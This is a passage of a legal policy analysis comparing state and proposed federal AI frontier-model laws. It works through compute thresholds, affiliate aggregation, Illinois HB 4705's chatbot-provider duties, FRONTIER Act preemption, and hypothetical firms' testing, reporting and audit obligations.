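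These laws do not add up affiliates' compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and its sister company then fine-tunes it with 4×10^25. The model is a frontier model because the two stages count together, for a total of 1.2×10^26. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so in California and New York there may be no frontier developer. A court might ignore an arrangement that served only to avoid the law, but adding affiliates' compute too would be safer.

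The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply more broadly than its coverage rules. In the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an order against a frontier developer also binds its affiliates, its successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The order applies to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and to models later trained largely on its outputs.

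Under these provisions, if the Secretary of Commerce suspended the model that Firm C, an independent modifier, had fine-tuned, the order would apply to Firm C's version. But the order might not bind Firm C itself, because Firm C is not an affiliate of the original developer and does not act in concert with it. In that case, Firm C would not face the $10 million daily penalty, which applies only to those whom the order binds. Such an order would not cover Firm A's existing model, because the provision on outputs covers only models developed after the order.

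### Universities and chatbot providers in Illinois HB 4705

Illinois HB 4705, a bill separate from the frontier law that the state enacted, shows how a statute can handle an entity with several roles. As introduced, the bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, excludes accredited colleges and universities from the term "frontier developer" to the extent that they are doing academic research. The words "to the extent" limit the exemption to that activity, so a university that trained a frontier model for research and then sold access to it could not claim the exemption for the sales.

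If a developer transfers full intellectual property rights in a frontier model to another company and keeps none, the bill treats the recipient as the frontier developer. Suppose a university transfers its model to a start-up but keeps the right to use it in research. The start-up does not become the frontier developer, because the transfer is incomplete and the start-up trained nothing itself. The university can claim the exemption for its research, which may leave nobody with duties for the start-up's product. The bill could avoid this by imposing duties on anyone who sells a model that an exempt institution trained.

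HB 4705's other new role is the "large chatbot provider", a company that offers a chatbot in Illinois and has at least $25 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. The chatbot must hold humanlike conversations, have at least a million monthly users and be likely to attract minors. A company that is both a frontier developer and a chatbot provider would publish a plan with a separate part for each role.

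| | Large frontier developer | Large chatbot provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Catastrophic risk | Death, injury or severe distress of a minor |
| Securing unreleased weights | Yes | No |
| Incident report | 15 days | 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $50,000 |

This is a good design because each duty goes with the role that creates the risk, but the bill's definition of "child safety risk" undermines it. The bill defines the term as a risk from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the frontier developer operates. A company that built a popular chatbot on a licensed model would have to publish a plan for child safety risks, although under the definition its chatbot could not present any. The attorney general could update four definitions by rule, including "large chatbot provider", but not "child safety risk".

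### How the FRONTIER Act would divide one company

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how deployers and users employ AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments.

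The earlier discussion draft proposed a three-year ban on state laws about model development. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment, for instance when they require a risk assessment before release for a system that employers will use. The July bill is clearer because it lists subjects. It also has no expiry date.

Some companies would have two regulators if Illinois passed HB 4705 and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. A company with both a frontier model and a popular chatbot would report on catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department and on child safety to the Illinois attorney general. That division is workable, since assessing the two risks takes different expertise. A failure that involved both risks, such as an update that disabled all of a model's safeguards, would require two reports.

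The clause creates a more serious problem for Firm A. It protects any "artificial intelligence developer", which includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, but the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. A state therefore could not designate Firm A for catastrophic risk, and neither could the Commerce Department. Congress could solve this by blocking state duties only for companies that have equivalent federal duties.

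Firm B has neither trained nor owned a model, so it can argue that it is "solely a deployer" and that the clause doesn't cover it. If it fine-tuned its supplier's model even slightly, it would arguably be a developer as well. States could still regulate its hiring decisions. Firm B doesn't fit the bill's narrow definition of "deploy", but a court would probably give "deployer" its ordinary meaning here, because the clause mentions deployers alongside users and civil rights laws.

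### Firm C in full

Suppose a US agency has designated suppliers of lending models that more than 200 banks rely on, and the agency can tailor the duties. Firm C's original model took 2×10^26 operations to train, and Firm C runs its fine-tuned version on its own servers.

| Activity | Firm C's duties | Left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Test the model before and after; record the data and changes | Weapons and cyberattack tests of the original, by its developer |
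| Selling to 400 banks | Framework for lending errors; yearly audit; fault reports; warnings to every bank | Deciding how far to rely on a score, by each bank |
| Hosting | Protect the weights and software from tampering; keep logs | Controlling staff access, by each bank |
| Its own lending | Notices, explanations and human review; checks of results by group | Nothing |

Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would show whether Firm C can rely on the original developer's safety tests. If fine-tuning on loan records left the safeguards intact and the software gives banks only a credit score, repeating the weapons tests would waste money. If the banks also get a chat window, and the fine-tuned model answers questions that the original refused, Firm C should have to do the tests itself.

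The rule should make the last company to change the product responsible for testing it as a whole. Firm C can't leave faults in the original model to its developer. That developer published the weights and may have no contract with Firm C, so it may not know about the lending product. If Firm C finds that the original model undervalues applicants from certain districts, it can correct the fault by further training, choose another model or stop selling the product.

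Firm C also competes with its customers. If it found that the model was underestimating defaults, it could correct its own lending first and let 400 rival banks keep making bad loans for a week. It should have to warn the banks no later than it warns its own loan officers. The banks may hesitate to send a competitor details of their losses, so they should be able to send confidential figures to the regulator and give Firm C only what it needs to find the fault.

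If the rule counted affiliates together, Firm C would remain in the class even if it split its business among separate companies. Suppose it sold the software through two subsidiaries that each served 200 banks. Neither would exceed the threshold alone, but their combined total of 400 would. Each subsidiary would then have the duties that apply to its own activities, and a third subsidiary that only managed office buildings would have none.

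Duplicate reporting could be a bigger nuisance than the duties themselves. If Firm C and all 400 banks each reported the same fault to a bank regulator, the designating agency and a state attorney general, officials would receive 1,203 reports. Firm C should file one report with the agency within 72 hours, listing the banks affected, and the agency should pass it to the other regulators. Each bank would then report only losses or unfair decisions that Firm C could not know about. Under a similar arrangement now in the EU AI Act, providers that the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to that office, which forwards the information to the national authority.

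A single report is risky if the company filing it has a reason to stay silent. A bank that tells Firm C about a fault should therefore get the number of the official report within the same 72 hours. If it doesn't, the bank should have to report the fault itself.

A shared audit would save much more. If each bank paid $50,000 for its own audit of the model, the total would be $20 million. If one audit of Firm C cost $800,000 and each bank spent $5,000 checking its own use, the total would be $2.8 million. Bank regulators would need access to the full audit, and the auditor should examine the software as the banks use it, since Firm C's own loan officers may use it differently.

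Duplicate reporting across states is harder to deal with. HB 4705 would let the attorney general accept compliance with an equivalent federal law or another state's law, but a report to another state would never replace one to Illinois. If 20 states had the same provision, Firm C would still file 20 reports. States could agree on one form and one place to send it without giving up their power to investigate.

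If the July FRONTIER Act became law, most of Firm C's state duties would probably survive. The bill's ban on state duties would not apply to tests for unfair refusals, because Firm C's lending is a use of AI and the tests don't concern catastrophic risk. The duty to report faults is less certain to survive. Firm C is a developer under the bill because it trains a model, and one part of the ban covers reports to states of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to catastrophes. Firm C could therefore argue that a state may not require it to report a serious lending fault, even though no federal duty would replace the state's. The headings in that section of the bill all refer to "frontier AI", which supports a narrower reading, but Congress could settle the matter by adding the word "catastrophic".
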